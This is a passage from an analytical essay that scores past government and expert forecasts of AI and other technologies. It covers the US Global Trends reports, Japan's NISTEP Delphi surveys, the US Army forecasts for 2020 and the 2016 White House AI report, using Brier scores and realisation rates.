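The analysts wrote that driverless cars "could begin to" ease congestion, cut accidents and let people work on the way to the office. Cars on test in 2012 still needed an attentive driver. Waymo has since removed the driver, a larger step than the analysts committed to. The congestion claim looks weaker, because Waymo's cars drive so many miles empty. These claims can't be scored as probabilities, because "could begin to" is consistent with almost any outcome.

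The claim best suited to scoring comes later, in the pages on farming. The analysts wrote that within five to ten years, autonomous tractors "probably will begin to take on a full range of roles" on large farms. The claim includes a probability word and a deadline, which a generous scorer would put at the end of 2022. US estimates at the time used the seven-term scale of 2007, on which "probably" is the fifth term. If the terms are evenly spaced, "probably" corresponds to a probability of about 0.643.

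In January 2022 John Deere unveiled a tractor that could till a field with nobody in the cab. Tilling was the only job it could do that way, so planting, spraying and harvesting still needed people.

| Reading of the outcome | Value | Analysts' score | Score for always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim failed | 0 | 0.413 | 0.25 |
| It half came true | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0 |
| It came true | 1 | 0.128 | 0.25 |

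The first row is the fairest, because one job is far from a full range. The words "begin to" could justify counting the forecast as half right. That lowers the analysts' score to 0.020, but it gives a perfect score to the simplest baseline, a constant forecast of 50%, so the analysts do worse than the baseline on both readings. They were too optimistic about machines in fields, while in the same pages they could not say whether AI would ever help people handle information.

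The summary of *Global Trends 2030* ends with eight "black swans", events that could cause great disruption. One, listed seven years before COVID-19, was a severe pandemic caused by a new respiratory pathogen. The others included a collapse of the euro, nuclear war and solar storms, but no breakthrough in computing.

### *Global Trends 2040* and the chart of machine intelligence

The sixth edition, *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress*, came out in January 2017, ten months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and looked ahead to 2035. Automation was more prominent than before. The analysts warned that mass automation was disrupting labour markets, and that automation and AI threatened to change industries faster than economies could adjust. This warning was about jobs and had no specific date or probability, but it shows that by 2017 the council regarded AI as a force in its own right, which it had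 not done in 2012.

*Global Trends 2040*, the seventh edition of the National Intelligence Council's report, gives AI its own section in the technology chapter, ahead of biotechnology and advanced materials. The analysts chose these three fields after consulting technology leaders. The report defines AI as cognition and creative problem solving by machines. It distinguishes narrow AI, which solves specific problems, from artificial general intelligence, a future system that "may match or exceed a human being's understanding and learning capacity".

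A chart then shows the trajectory of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060. The examples of narrow AI, labelled as systems that "perform one specific task", are aeroplane autopilots, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. AGI appears beyond them, with the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

The chapter does not mention language models, although OpenAI had described GPT-3 ten months before the council published. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions, do simple arithmetic and write short news articles, without having been trained specifically for any of these tasks. It fell far short of human ability and its answers were often wrong, but it was not limited to one specific task either, so it fitted neither half of the chart.

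The chart therefore erred more in its account of the present than in its forecast. An official who studied it in March 2021 would have pictured single-purpose machines, then a gap, then possibly a machine equal to a person. The important development of the next five years happened in that gap. ChatGPT, released 20 months later, gave the public a system that could attempt almost any desk task, though it did some well and others badly.

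A reasonable defence is that long reports take time to write and clear, GPT-3 was new, and researchers disagreed about whether making such models larger would make them much more capable. The analysts also had to cover space, materials, biotechnology and the internet of things in the same dozen pages. But they thought the pace of change mattered, and wrote in the same chapter that the time to develop and deploy technologies was shrinking "from decades to years and sometimes faster". The only date they gave for a result on the AI pages was 2040, whereas for connected devices they quoted an estimate of 64 billion by 2025.

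The council's answer of "unclear" on AGI was honest, but it cannot be scored because it cannot be wrong. Even now, whether AGI has arrived depends on which part of the definition is tested. The evidence on capability is strong, since Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Williams reports. The evidence on the ability to learn a job is weaker, because language models do most of their learning before release, and none of those that Hong tested on real work met Epoch AI's standard. Still, an official planning a twenty-year programme would have wanted to know whether the council thought AGI more likely in 2035 or 2060. The analysts could have used the chart's axis to give a probability for each decade.

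Nearly all the other AI statements use "will". The analysts wrote that by 2040 AI applications will benefit almost every aspect of life, including health care, transport, education, farming and "improved software for everyday tasks", and that AI will transform almost all industries. The claim about everyday software has already come true. If a scorer reads "will" as "almost certain" and uses the midpoint of 0.97, the claim earns a nearly perfect score of (1 − 0.97)² = 0.0009. But anyone who followed technology in 2021 would have predicted the same, so a baseline forecaster would have earned the same score, and the claim shows no forecasting skill.

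The analysts were more useful on the conditions around AI. They expected intense rivalry between the United States and China over talent, markets and standards, and an advantage for countries that could afford to invest early. They saw that the largest technology companies rivaled some states in resources and influence, and they expected realistic synthetic media to spread. All of this was visible in 2021, but the analysts gave it the right prominence. They also listed "runaway AI" among low-probability events at the end of the chapter.

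Burrows (2021), the principal author of three earlier editions, criticised the scenarios in *Reading between the lines of the US intelligence community's latest reports*. He praised the report's bluntness about China but thought the five scenarios worked through the possible relations between China and the West "in an almost mechanical way". He would have preferred analysts to choose one global challenge and show how it could change humanity. He also suggested a scenario about whether AI will empower or disempower people.

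Burrows had seen the council's method change from the inside. In the mid-1990s the council thought it enough to describe trends, because it took US leadership for granted. A decade later it decided that change was the dominant pattern and made scenarios the core of its work. He acknowledged mixed results, calling the caliphate scenario a "home run" and others "not as prescient". His question about AI was a good one for April 2021 because it concerned control and dependence, which an analyst could have explored without knowing when AGI would arrive.

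### The US statements compared

| Edition | AI in the pages on technology | Strongest statement on AI or autonomous machines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2015* (December 2000) | Never named in the science and technology chapter | None | Two omissions: driverless vehicles and neural networks |
| *Global Trends 2025* (November 2008), through SRI's background paper | Eight mentions in SRI's paper, all in the robot chapter | Truly intelligent robots are "unlikely" by 2025 | 0.106 for robots, 0.456 for AI by inference |
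| *Global Trends 2030* (December 2012) | Named once in the pages on information technology, robots and vehicles | Autonomous tractors "probably" begin a full range of farm roles by 2022 | 0.413 |
| *Global Trends 2030* (December 2012) | The same single mention | Whether AI will help people use their data is "highly uncertain" | No probability |
| *Paradox of Progress* (January 2017) | Prominent, as a cause of disruption | Automation and AI threaten to change industries faster than economies can adjust | No date or probability |
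| *Global Trends 2040* (March 2021) | A section and a chart; no mention of language models | AI will benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040 | Too safe to show skill |
| *Global Trends 2040* (March 2021) | The same | The arrival and capability of AGI are "unclear" | No probability |

The few numerical scores cannot support an average, because the 0.456 rests on an inference, the tractor score depends on how strictly a reader interprets "full range", and the table omits the 1997 and 2004 editions. The more reliable finding is that the reports make few claims that can be scored. The analysts paid far more attention to AI in 2021 than in 2000, but they were no more willing to give a date or a probability for what it would be able to do. The two claims with numbers in the last column both concern physical machines.

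That may reflect where the council's analysts thought AI would matter. They treated software mainly as a way to store, move and search information. Before a program that writes and reasons existed, it was harder to picture than a robot or a tractor, so it was harder to ask when one would be ready.

### The UK's *Global Strategic Trends*

The UK Ministry of Defence has looked further ahead than the US council. Its in-house think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, published editions of *Global Strategic Trends* in 2007, 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2024. Their end dates are 2036, 2040, 2045, 2050 and 2055 respectively. The earliest of these is still ten years away, so no edition can be fully assessed yet, and any AI claim tied to an end date can be judged only on progress so far.

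The 2014 edition says that robots, defined as machines that carry out complex tasks without the direct involvement of a human operator, are likely to be as ubiquitous in 2045 as computers were in 2014. The claim has a date, a probability word and a comparison that later readers can check by counting. By those standards, it is better than any claim about AI in the technology chapter of *Global Trends 2040*.

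Twelve of the forecast's 31 years have passed. Physical robots are still far from that common, and there is little sign in the outcome record of rapid change in homes. Software agents, which also carry out complex tasks without an operator, have spread much faster. If a scorer counted them as robots, the claim could come true well before 2045. But the British writers were clearly thinking of machines that move about, so it is fairer to count only those and record the spread of software agents separately. Like SRI's analysts in 2008, they assumed that an autonomous machine would have a body.

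The long horizon suits the ministry's purpose, since warships and aircraft can stay in service for thirty years or more, but it suits AI badly. Between the 2018 and 2024 editions, language models went from a research subject to a product with hundreds of millions of users. The 2024 edition was the first that could draw on that experience. It looks 31 years ahead, so it needed forecasts for earlier dates if readers were to learn anything from its accuracy before the technology had changed several times over.

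### The end of the US series

The US council never published an edition of *Global Trends* written after ChatGPT's release. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the report, and scrapping the edition it had drafted for that year. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* gives both sides of the debate over her decision.

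Gabbard's office said that her team had carefully reviewed the draft and found that it violated professional standards of analysis. The office said the writers did this to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all the current president's national security priorities", and that the group had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for".

Critics thought the administration was the one with a political motive. Former officials told The New York Times that the reports' treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's message supporting fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever followed a political agenda. He said the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change without it, and called the attack on the analysts' professionalism "basically offensive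 and wrong".

The official statement charges that the draft broke the standards and, separately, that it disagreed with the president's priorities. Only the first charge is about quality, and an outsider with the text could check it by looking for weak sourcing or careless use of probability words. The second charge does not describe a breach, because ICD 203, the directive that sets the standards, requires analysis to be independent of political considerations. The statement, as quoted by Straight Arrow News, gives no example of a faulty passage, so the charge about quality remains an assertion. The former officials' account explains the timing better, but it is an interpretation of motive by people who opposed the decision.

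Neither side mentioned AI. The closure still matters for judging official foresight on the subject, because the eighth edition would have been the council's first chance to revise its chart to account for systems that are neither narrow nor general. A future administration could restart the work, but it would have to hire a new team and gather the material again, and each edition took months to prepare before a new president arrived.

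## Official surveys and military forecasts that have been checked afterwards

Japan's national Delphi surveys contain thousands of dated statements, whereas the US trend reports contain only a handful of AI claims that can be scored. NISTEP, the government institute that runs the Japanese surveys, has checked the outcomes of the early statements. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) covers the surveys of 1971, 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992, which list 4,320 topics in total.

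### How NISTEP runs a survey and checks it later

Each survey topic is a short statement about something that scientists will explain, engineers will develop or the public will widely use. One 1992 topic was "Development of an HIV vaccine", which the experts expected in 2003. For the 2010 survey, 2,900 experts answered questions on 832 topics in November 2009 and again in February 2010, after seeing the group's first answers (NISTEP, *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight*, 2010).

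The organisers use the median of the experts' answers as the forecast year for each topic, so half the experts expected it to be achieved by that year and half expected it later. In the Japanese original of the article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), Yokoo warns against reading much more into the median. The 1971 experts gave 2000 as the year for a cloning technique, and in Yokoo's view this meant only that about half of them thought it possible in the long run.

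This makes a single topic useless for measuring skill. If the middle year counts as a 50% probability, the Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the topic comes true on time. A large set of topics is more useful. The results also show the years by which a quarter and three quarters of the answers fall, so a scorer could test whether roughly half of all topics come true between those two years. (This treats the share of experts as a probability, which is itself an assumption.)

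The second round of questions has a modest effect. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared the rounds of the 2015 survey and found that the median answer moved for about 20% of topics, usually to two or three years later. The spread of answers narrowed for about half the topics, to around five years. Some of that narrowing may come from better judgment, but some comes from people moving towards the majority.

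The 1997 survey showed the weakness of relying on the middle answer. The experts expected a method of cloning livestock from ordinary body cells to reach practical use in 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep just after they had answered. Dolly was a laboratory success, which falls short of practical use, but Yokoo still treats the case as typical. Any experts who saw the breakthrough coming were a minority, so they had no effect on the published year.

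To check the old surveys for the 2010 exercise, NISTEP divided the topics among twelve expert panels, which discussed each topic and judged it fully realised, partly realised or not realised. "Partly realised" covered topics of which only some elements had come about, and topics that had come true on one reading of the wording but not on another. The panels gave a reason for each failure. They did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it is often hard to say when a technology arrived, so their verdicts show whether something had happened by the time of the check but not how well the experts had judged the timing.

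### What partial credit does to the results

A survey's realisation rate is the share of its topics that came true fully or partly. Yokoo puts it at about 70% for the five surveys together, as of the 2010 exercise. NISTEP also had results from earlier checks, made when each survey was roughly twenty years old. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, compared these results in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a study of why the rates differ. The last three columns of the table apply three possible rules for counting partial success to the study's figures.

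| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Partial counts for nothing | Partial counts half | Partial counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 28% | 46% | 64% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 21% | 52.5% | 84% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 20% | 45.5% | 71% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 16% | 43.5% | 71% |
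| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 10% | 39% | 68% |

The experts surveyed in 1992 were right about 10%, 39% or 68% of their topics, depending on how partial success is counted. The ranking of the surveys also depends on this choice. The 1971 survey comes out best if partial success counts for nothing and worst if it counts in full. Japanese foresight can therefore appear to have declined or held steady, depending on the scoring rule.

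The fall in full successes in the table, from 28% to 10%, is weak evidence that the experts got worse, because the Institute for Future Engineering found that the questions had changed. Topics about widespread use rose from 19% of the list in 1971 to 27% in 1992. These are hard to judge because they depend on social conditions, so panels often call them partly realised. Over the same period, the share of topics that the experts expected fairly soon fell from 24% to under 2%. This also made the list harder, since Yokoo found that topics with early forecast years came true more often.

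The 1992 survey looked ahead to 2020, so many of its topics were not yet due when the panels judged them in 2009. In life science, the panels found that 29 of the 46 topics forecast for 2010 or later (63%) were already fully or partly realised, close to the 68% for the whole survey. Biology may have moved faster than the experts expected, or the panels may have been lenient. Yokoo lists thirteen topics across all fields that came true more than five years early, and all of them were judged "partially realized". One is space tourism around the Earth, forecast for 2016. The panel presumably gave partial credit because a few very rich people had paid for trips to the International Space Station by 2009. In energy and space only one or two topics arrived early, so any leniency did not help every field equally.

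In Yokoo's account, information and communication had a high share of full successes, whereas transport and energy had low realisation rates. For about 30% of the failed communication topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys, the panels gave an unusual reason for the failure, the arrival of a different technology. In 1992, for example, the experts correctly foresaw the demand for international digital communication, but they expected a network of digital telephone lines to meet it in almost every country by 2004. The internet met it instead.

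NISTEP has since extended the checks to the surveys of 1997 and 2001. *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2022) describes the work, and *科学技術の中長期展望に対する評価* (Kurogi and Yokoo, 2023) is NISTEP's own evaluation of the twenty-year record. The new check covered 1,596 topics, including 147 from the 1992 survey that the panels had found unrealised. It was more rigorous than a panel discussion because researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, sent the topics they could not settle to NISTEP's network of experts, and then took the results to specialists for a final verdict.

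The rate was again about 70%, which is odd because both the list of topics and the method of checking were different. Experts may foresee the broad direction of research equally well in every decade, or topics of this kind, judged with a generous middle category, may tend to score near 70% whoever writes them. We would need a baseline to tell which explanation is right, such as the rate for topics written by students or for a list of technologies that were already being developed.

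Britain came close to having a record of its own. *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), from Parliament's science and technology office (POST), describes how the government's Technology Foresight Programme set up fifteen panels in the 1990s to look at trends over the next 10 to 20 years. According to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), the first round included a Delphi survey, but this was dropped from the second, whose organisers cared more about creating a "forward thinking culture". Brandes (2009) later assessed the experts' estimates in *The UK technology foresight programme*, too late to inform the second round.

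### The AI topics

Few topics in the Japanese surveys concern AI. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched NISTEP's database of some 10,000 topics for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent and found 122. The 1992 survey has 14 among its 1,149 topics. If all 14 had changed from realised to unrealised, the survey's realisation rate would have fallen by 1.2 percentage points. A rate of about 70% is therefore compatible with any success rate on the AI topics, from 0 to 100%.

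The number of AI topics rose and fell with the popularity of the field:

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics that name AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa of NISTEP link the two high points to the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010. Panels settle their topics a few years before publication, so the list reflects researchers' interests at that time. In 2005 the only AI topic was a chip that could understand emotions. The low point came in 2010, two years before the ImageNet result, when the panels wrote 832 topics for a survey looking ahead to 2040 and none of them named AI.

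A search for the term will miss some relevant topics, as it did with SRI's paper. The 2010 survey included automated driving as a way to get more out of motorways, but an official who read the whole list in 2010 would have found no sign that AI deserved attention as a field. The US lists of 2007 and *Global Trends 2030* have the same gap, although the Japanese survey listed 832 topics and the SRI analysts kept only six.

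Yokoo gives forecast years for three topics that bear on AI. The oldest forecast is from 1977, when experts expected programming by voice to become practical in 1996. The panel that checked it for the 2010 exercise found it unrealised and attributed this to few people needing it. Software agents in 2025 can write a program from a user's spoken description. If that counts, the forecast came true about 29 years late. The panel was also wrong about demand, because many people turned out to want a machine that could turn an ordinary request into a program, even though they had little use for dictating code line by line.

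In 1992 the experts expected AI "that mimics the thought process in the brain" by 2017. In late 2009 the panel judged that it was already partly realised, so the topic is on Yokoo's list of early arrivals. Artificial neural networks, which loosely copy the connections between brain cells, had existed since the 1950s, so a generous judge could have called the topic partly realised in 1992. A strict judge could deny that even now, because language models learn very differently from brains. A third judge could call the forecast on time, because the transformer dates from 2017. Nobody can score a topic that allows all three verdicts, and NISTEP would have done better to record it as untestable.

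The remaining topic, also from 1992, was a forecast that by 2009 advances in verification would make it quick to develop large programs without errors. The panel found it unrealised because of technical difficulty. It remains unrealised for ordinary software in December 2026, although the tools have improved a great deal, as Lean's check of the Riemann proof showed.

For most other AI topics, Kishimoto and Tomizawa report the experts' ratings of importance on an index that runs up to 100. The averages in the first five surveys were between about 60 and 72, however the topics were later judged. These ratings show which uses of AI the experts thought worth pursuing, but they are not predictions, so they cannot be given Brier scores.

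| Survey | Topic | Importance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Robots that work in space | 90 | Partly realised; people still direct most of the work |
| 1987 | Teaching AI with an experienced teacher's knowledge | 51 | Largely realised in knowledge since ChatGPT, less so in managing a pupil |
| 1987 | AI that advises families at home | 30 | Realised since ChatGPT in 2022 |
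| 1992 | Conversational AI that suggests hints for new ideas | 49 | Realised since ChatGPT in 2022 |
| 2015 | AI that understands speech and joins a conversation | 72 | Realised |
| 2019 | Robots that relieve the shortage of farm workers | 89 | Not realised beyond single jobs |
| 2019 | AI that drafts legal documents | 72 | Realised, with errors that a lawyer must catch |
| 2025 | AI that forms hypotheses, then tests and proves them | 72 | Realised in mathematics, only partly in laboratory science |
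| 2025 | General-purpose AI at or above expert level | 79 | Realised on many well-defined problems, not on a whole job |

The experts of 1987 and 1992 gave their lowest marks to advice at home, teaching and help with ideas, which now account for much of what people do with chatbots. They gave their highest marks to robots in orbit and to the safe take-off and landing of aircraft (89). These ratings were a sensible view of what a country needed in 1987, but a poor guide to what AI would do first. The 2019 experts, who had seen AlphaGo, still rated farm robots well above legal drafting, but legal drafting came first, through language models. The US analysts of 2012 had made a similar mistake about tractors.

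Importance ratings from different decades may not be strictly comparable, because each survey had different experts. Comparing ratings within a single survey is safer and leads to the same conclusion.

The 2025 survey shows how quickly a long-range list can now go out of date. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), the invitation to take part, describes about 836 topics that look ahead to 2055. The last answers were due in mid-September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1. The Olympiad results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed by November 2026, and AI had overtaken part of the list within about two years of the experts' answers.

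The 2025 panels did at least ask about the right things, including general-purpose AI, AI that can explain its decisions, and measures to deal with a "singularity" in which AI surpasses humans. The experts rated the singularity topic at 78. The 2019 survey had already asked about a society in which AI leaves 30% of working-age people without jobs, and the experts rated that topic at 62, among the lower ratings that year. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 ST Foresight 2019 の概要* (2019) reports that the 2019 survey had 702 topics and about 5,300 experts.

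### American forecasts of military technology for 2020

In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, many American writers forecast how armies would fight in 2020. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018), then chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, checked these writers' technology forecasts and found an average accuracy of 76%. The study is the best-known evidence that long-range military forecasts work.

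Most of the forecasts that Kott and Perconti checked were not official. Their five sources were a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a magazine article that collected other people's forecasts, a report by Michael Vickers for a defence think tank, the findings of an Army project called Army After Next, and a novel by Ralph Peters, who was an Army intelligence officer at the time. Only Army After Next was a government exercise. It supplied 14 of the 95 statements they first extracted, while O'Hanlon's book supplied 33. The sample does not include the Army's own *STAR 21*. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the sources, so their study gives no accuracy figure for official forecasts.

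The assessors had 81 statements after merging duplicates and leaving out anything that was too vague to assess or came from a source without a clear date. They also removed qualifiers, so a writer who thought a technology possible if research went well was listed as having said it would exist by 2020. This treats careful and confident forecasters alike. It can hurt careful forecasters by counting a possibility that did not happen as a failed prediction, or help them by giving full marks for something they said only might happen.

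Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the Army, then judged the statements in their own fields. Each statement received four to ten judgments. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, a technologically advanced country had successfully tested a complete system, put one on sale or fielded one, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require wide use, because armies often wait for a war before they buy. The judges could also give partial credit, from 0.2 for "somewhat true" to 0.8 for "mostly true". When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges.

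The average of 0.76 depends much less on partial credit than the Japanese rates do, because 71 of the 81 statements ended up as simply true or false. Accuracy is 81% if statements that scored at least 0.5 count as correct, and 73% (59 of 81) if only those above 0.5 count. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to a direction in which research has advanced and is still being funded. That figure is useful to a laboratory choosing projects, but it is a very weak measure of forecasting, since a technology can meet the standard while remaining decades away.

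| Category | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons that hit targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons that hit targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The 38 statements about information technologies average 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies average 0.65. If the two groups were equally easy to forecast, a gap this large would appear by chance about 0.4% of the time, or 3.5% if half-true statements count as incorrect. An earlier study by Richard Albright, which Kott and Perconti cite, similarly found that forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% right on computers and communications and less than 50% right in other fields.

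Their review also includes a 2013 study with a far lower success rate, in which Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of technology forecasts with horizons of eleven years or more succeeded. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the stated year by no more than 30% of its horizon, or six years for a twenty-year forecast. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020, so one that arrived in 1999 counted as a success. The different rules probably explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%, and the lower figure is more relevant to an official who needs to know when a technology will arrive.

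The scores also have no baseline. O'Hanlon predicted that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS radar planes had already done in the 1991 Gulf War, and that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Someone who predicted only that the technology of 1999 would continue to exist would have scored well on statements like these. The list also includes opposing forecasts. Peters forecast an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and O'Hanlon forecast that no ground or air platform would have one, so at least one of them was bound to score well.

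Kott and Perconti did not score technologies that the forecasts failed to mention, which they call perhaps a "far more profound limitation" than the vagueness of old forecasts. They argue that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one. A country that fails to foresee an important weapon may first encounter it when an enemy already has it.

#### Whether the high average applies to AI

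The high score for information technologies rests on statements about radar that sees through foliage, helmets with cameras, jamming, computer viruses and networks that give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, so it is less encouraging for AI than it may seem. About ten of the 81 statements require machines that recognise things or act by themselves, including guns that automatically find and fire at a target, sensors that recognise targets, and swarms of armed drones. These were good forecasts, and *Disruptive Civil Technologies*, written twelve years later, had nothing as specific about AI. None of the 81 statements is about a machine that writes, converses or programs.

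Even the statements on autonomy can come true without much AI. Eight judges scored the statement that a tank or gun would operate unmanned. Six rated it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0. A tank that a soldier steers by radio would make the statement true, so the high scores may reflect good remote control.

Albright's explanation for the success with computers suggests that forecasts may be less reliable without a trend to extend. Computing power had been growing and its price falling steadily for years before 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Kott makes a broader version of this argument in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019). He plotted the power of weapons from longbows to modern tanks, measured by the energy they can direct at a target per second for each kilogram of the whole system. That power doubled about every 60 years until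 the 1830s and has doubled about every 15 years since. In his view, disruptive inventions keep such a trend going because each one takes over as the last reaches its limits.

Extrapolating a trend works only for forecasters who already have the right thing to measure. A forecaster in the 1990s could have extended the trend in computing power to make a fair estimate of the chips of 2020, but not of what software could do with them. Nobody had a long series of measurements of AI's general ability. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete is an attempt at one, but it came decades too late for these forecasters. The better forecasts on Kott and Perconti's list concern sensors and communications, for which engineers had decades of measurements.

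Kott wants armies to make forecasts continuously and learn from their mistakes, and his own study is a good example of such learning. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, presented the study's main result to the NATO Defense College, which trains the alliance's senior officers and officials. Kott was by then an independent consultant, and Perconti was chief technology officer of Leonardo DRS, a defence company. Their summary puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition, and recommends using such forecasts to guide NATO's research decisions. It doesn't mention that accuracy differed between information and physical technologies, or that the study didn't score developments the forecasts had missed. A planner who read only that summary could easily take 76% as the chance that NATO's own forecast about AI will prove right, which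 the study never tested.

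## Government reports about AI itself, 2016 to 2021

The general outlooks gave AI a few pages at most. From 2016, governments also published reports devoted to it, which relied heavily on AI researchers. If the general outlooks went wrong because their analysts knew too little about the field, these reports should have done better.

### The White House's twenty-year forecast

The most definite forecast in these reports is in the opening letter of the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that it was "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people in "broadly-applicable intelligence" within 20 years. The letter is dated 12 October 2016, so the forecast runs to October 2036. In the main text, a committee of officials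 agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". By general AI, the committee meant a system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

"Will not" is much stronger than "very unlikely", which means 5–20% on the ODNI scale. The letter has both a date and a probability word, so it is the version to score. At a probability of 0.125, the middle of the range, its forecast scores 0.016 if no such machine exists by October 2036 and 0.766 if one does.

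Nobody can enter that score yet, but its expected value depends on *p*, the chance of general AI by October 2036. The letter's expected score is 0.016 + 0.75*p*, which beats always forecasting 50% only when *p* is below about 31%. Machines do not meet the committee's definition today. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed in November 2026, and none of the models that Hong tested did Epoch AI's work to its standard. But AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reports, and the length of the tasks it can complete has been doubling every few months. With ten years left, a chance below 31% is hard to defend.

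The officials' own 2016 report contained grounds for a higher figure. One footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to "centuries from now". The report later cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. A 50% chance by 2040, spread evenly over the intervening years, implies a chance of more than 40% by October 2036.

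The officials set this survey aside as highly uncertain and relied on the field's history of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. That history is a good reason to distrust confident early dates, but it doesn't justify confidence in late ones. The officials knew that experts had also underestimated progress. They reported that the best error rate on an image-recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, faster than AI experts had expected. They also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip.

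The best part of the report is its list of warning signs. Officials had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting close. Some expected a single system to handle a widening range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine housecleaning a person can do. Others expected one method to replace the separate methods that AI then used for different jobs. A third group pointed to particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. Their example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then quickly learns Chinese–French translation, or poetry in Russian.

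No robot can yet clean a house as a person does. But in May 2020, GPT-3 showed that one method, next-word prediction, could handle many tasks, and that a model could learn a new task from a few examples. An official tracking the list would have seen two of its signs appear more than sixteen years before the end of the letter's forecast period. The National Science and Technology Council had recommended regular reports to senior officials on such milestones. The list can't be scored because it has no dates or probabilities, but it gave readers developments to watch for, which *Global Trends 2040* did not do five years later.

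The officials anticipated the speed of progress less well. Researchers told them that major advances in computer science had historically taken 15 years or more to move from the laboratory to industrial maturity. ChatGPT was released about five and a half years after the research paper that introduced the transformer, although the interval is much longer if measured from the neural networks of the 1980s.

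The officials wrote in the report that larger, faster computers had made much larger networks possible, and that the success of these networks had surprised some experts. They used this to explain the enthusiasm of 2016 and did not ask what would happen if the networks kept growing. For the near future they expected rapid progress in specialised AI, with machines overtaking people on more and more tasks, and the White House repeated that expectation in its December 2016 report on automation and jobs. The expectation was correct, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the previous five years would have written the same.

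Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the report's comparison of AI's promise with the effects of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and wanted to avoid alarming the public, but that is a guess about their motives.

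### JASON and the limits of computing power

JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, mostly on defence. The Defense Department asked it to explain recent advances in AI to technical readers and describe how they might bear on AGI, which JASON defined as machines that can do any task a person might do. JASON heard only unclassified briefings, largely from academics. It concluded in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and that the new techniques "may impact AGI only modestly".

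The first statement was fair in January 2017. The second was a forecast, and it turned out badly, because the systems that now come closest to AGI are deep neural networks, the technique JASON was describing. The scientists reasoned from chess and Go. In 1997 people had thought that a computer would need something like human intuition to play Go well, but AlphaGo won with neural networks, a fast search through possible moves and a great deal of practice. JASON took this as a recurring pattern, in which a special-purpose machine masters a task that had seemed to need general intelligence. The pattern held for both games, but someone who expects it to continue will discount each new success, including that of a machine that isn't special-purpose.

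JASON's scientists had reported no present signs of a revolution. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, made a stronger claim in its summary that month, placing sentient machines "somewhere far over the horizon" and perhaps permanently in the realm of fiction.

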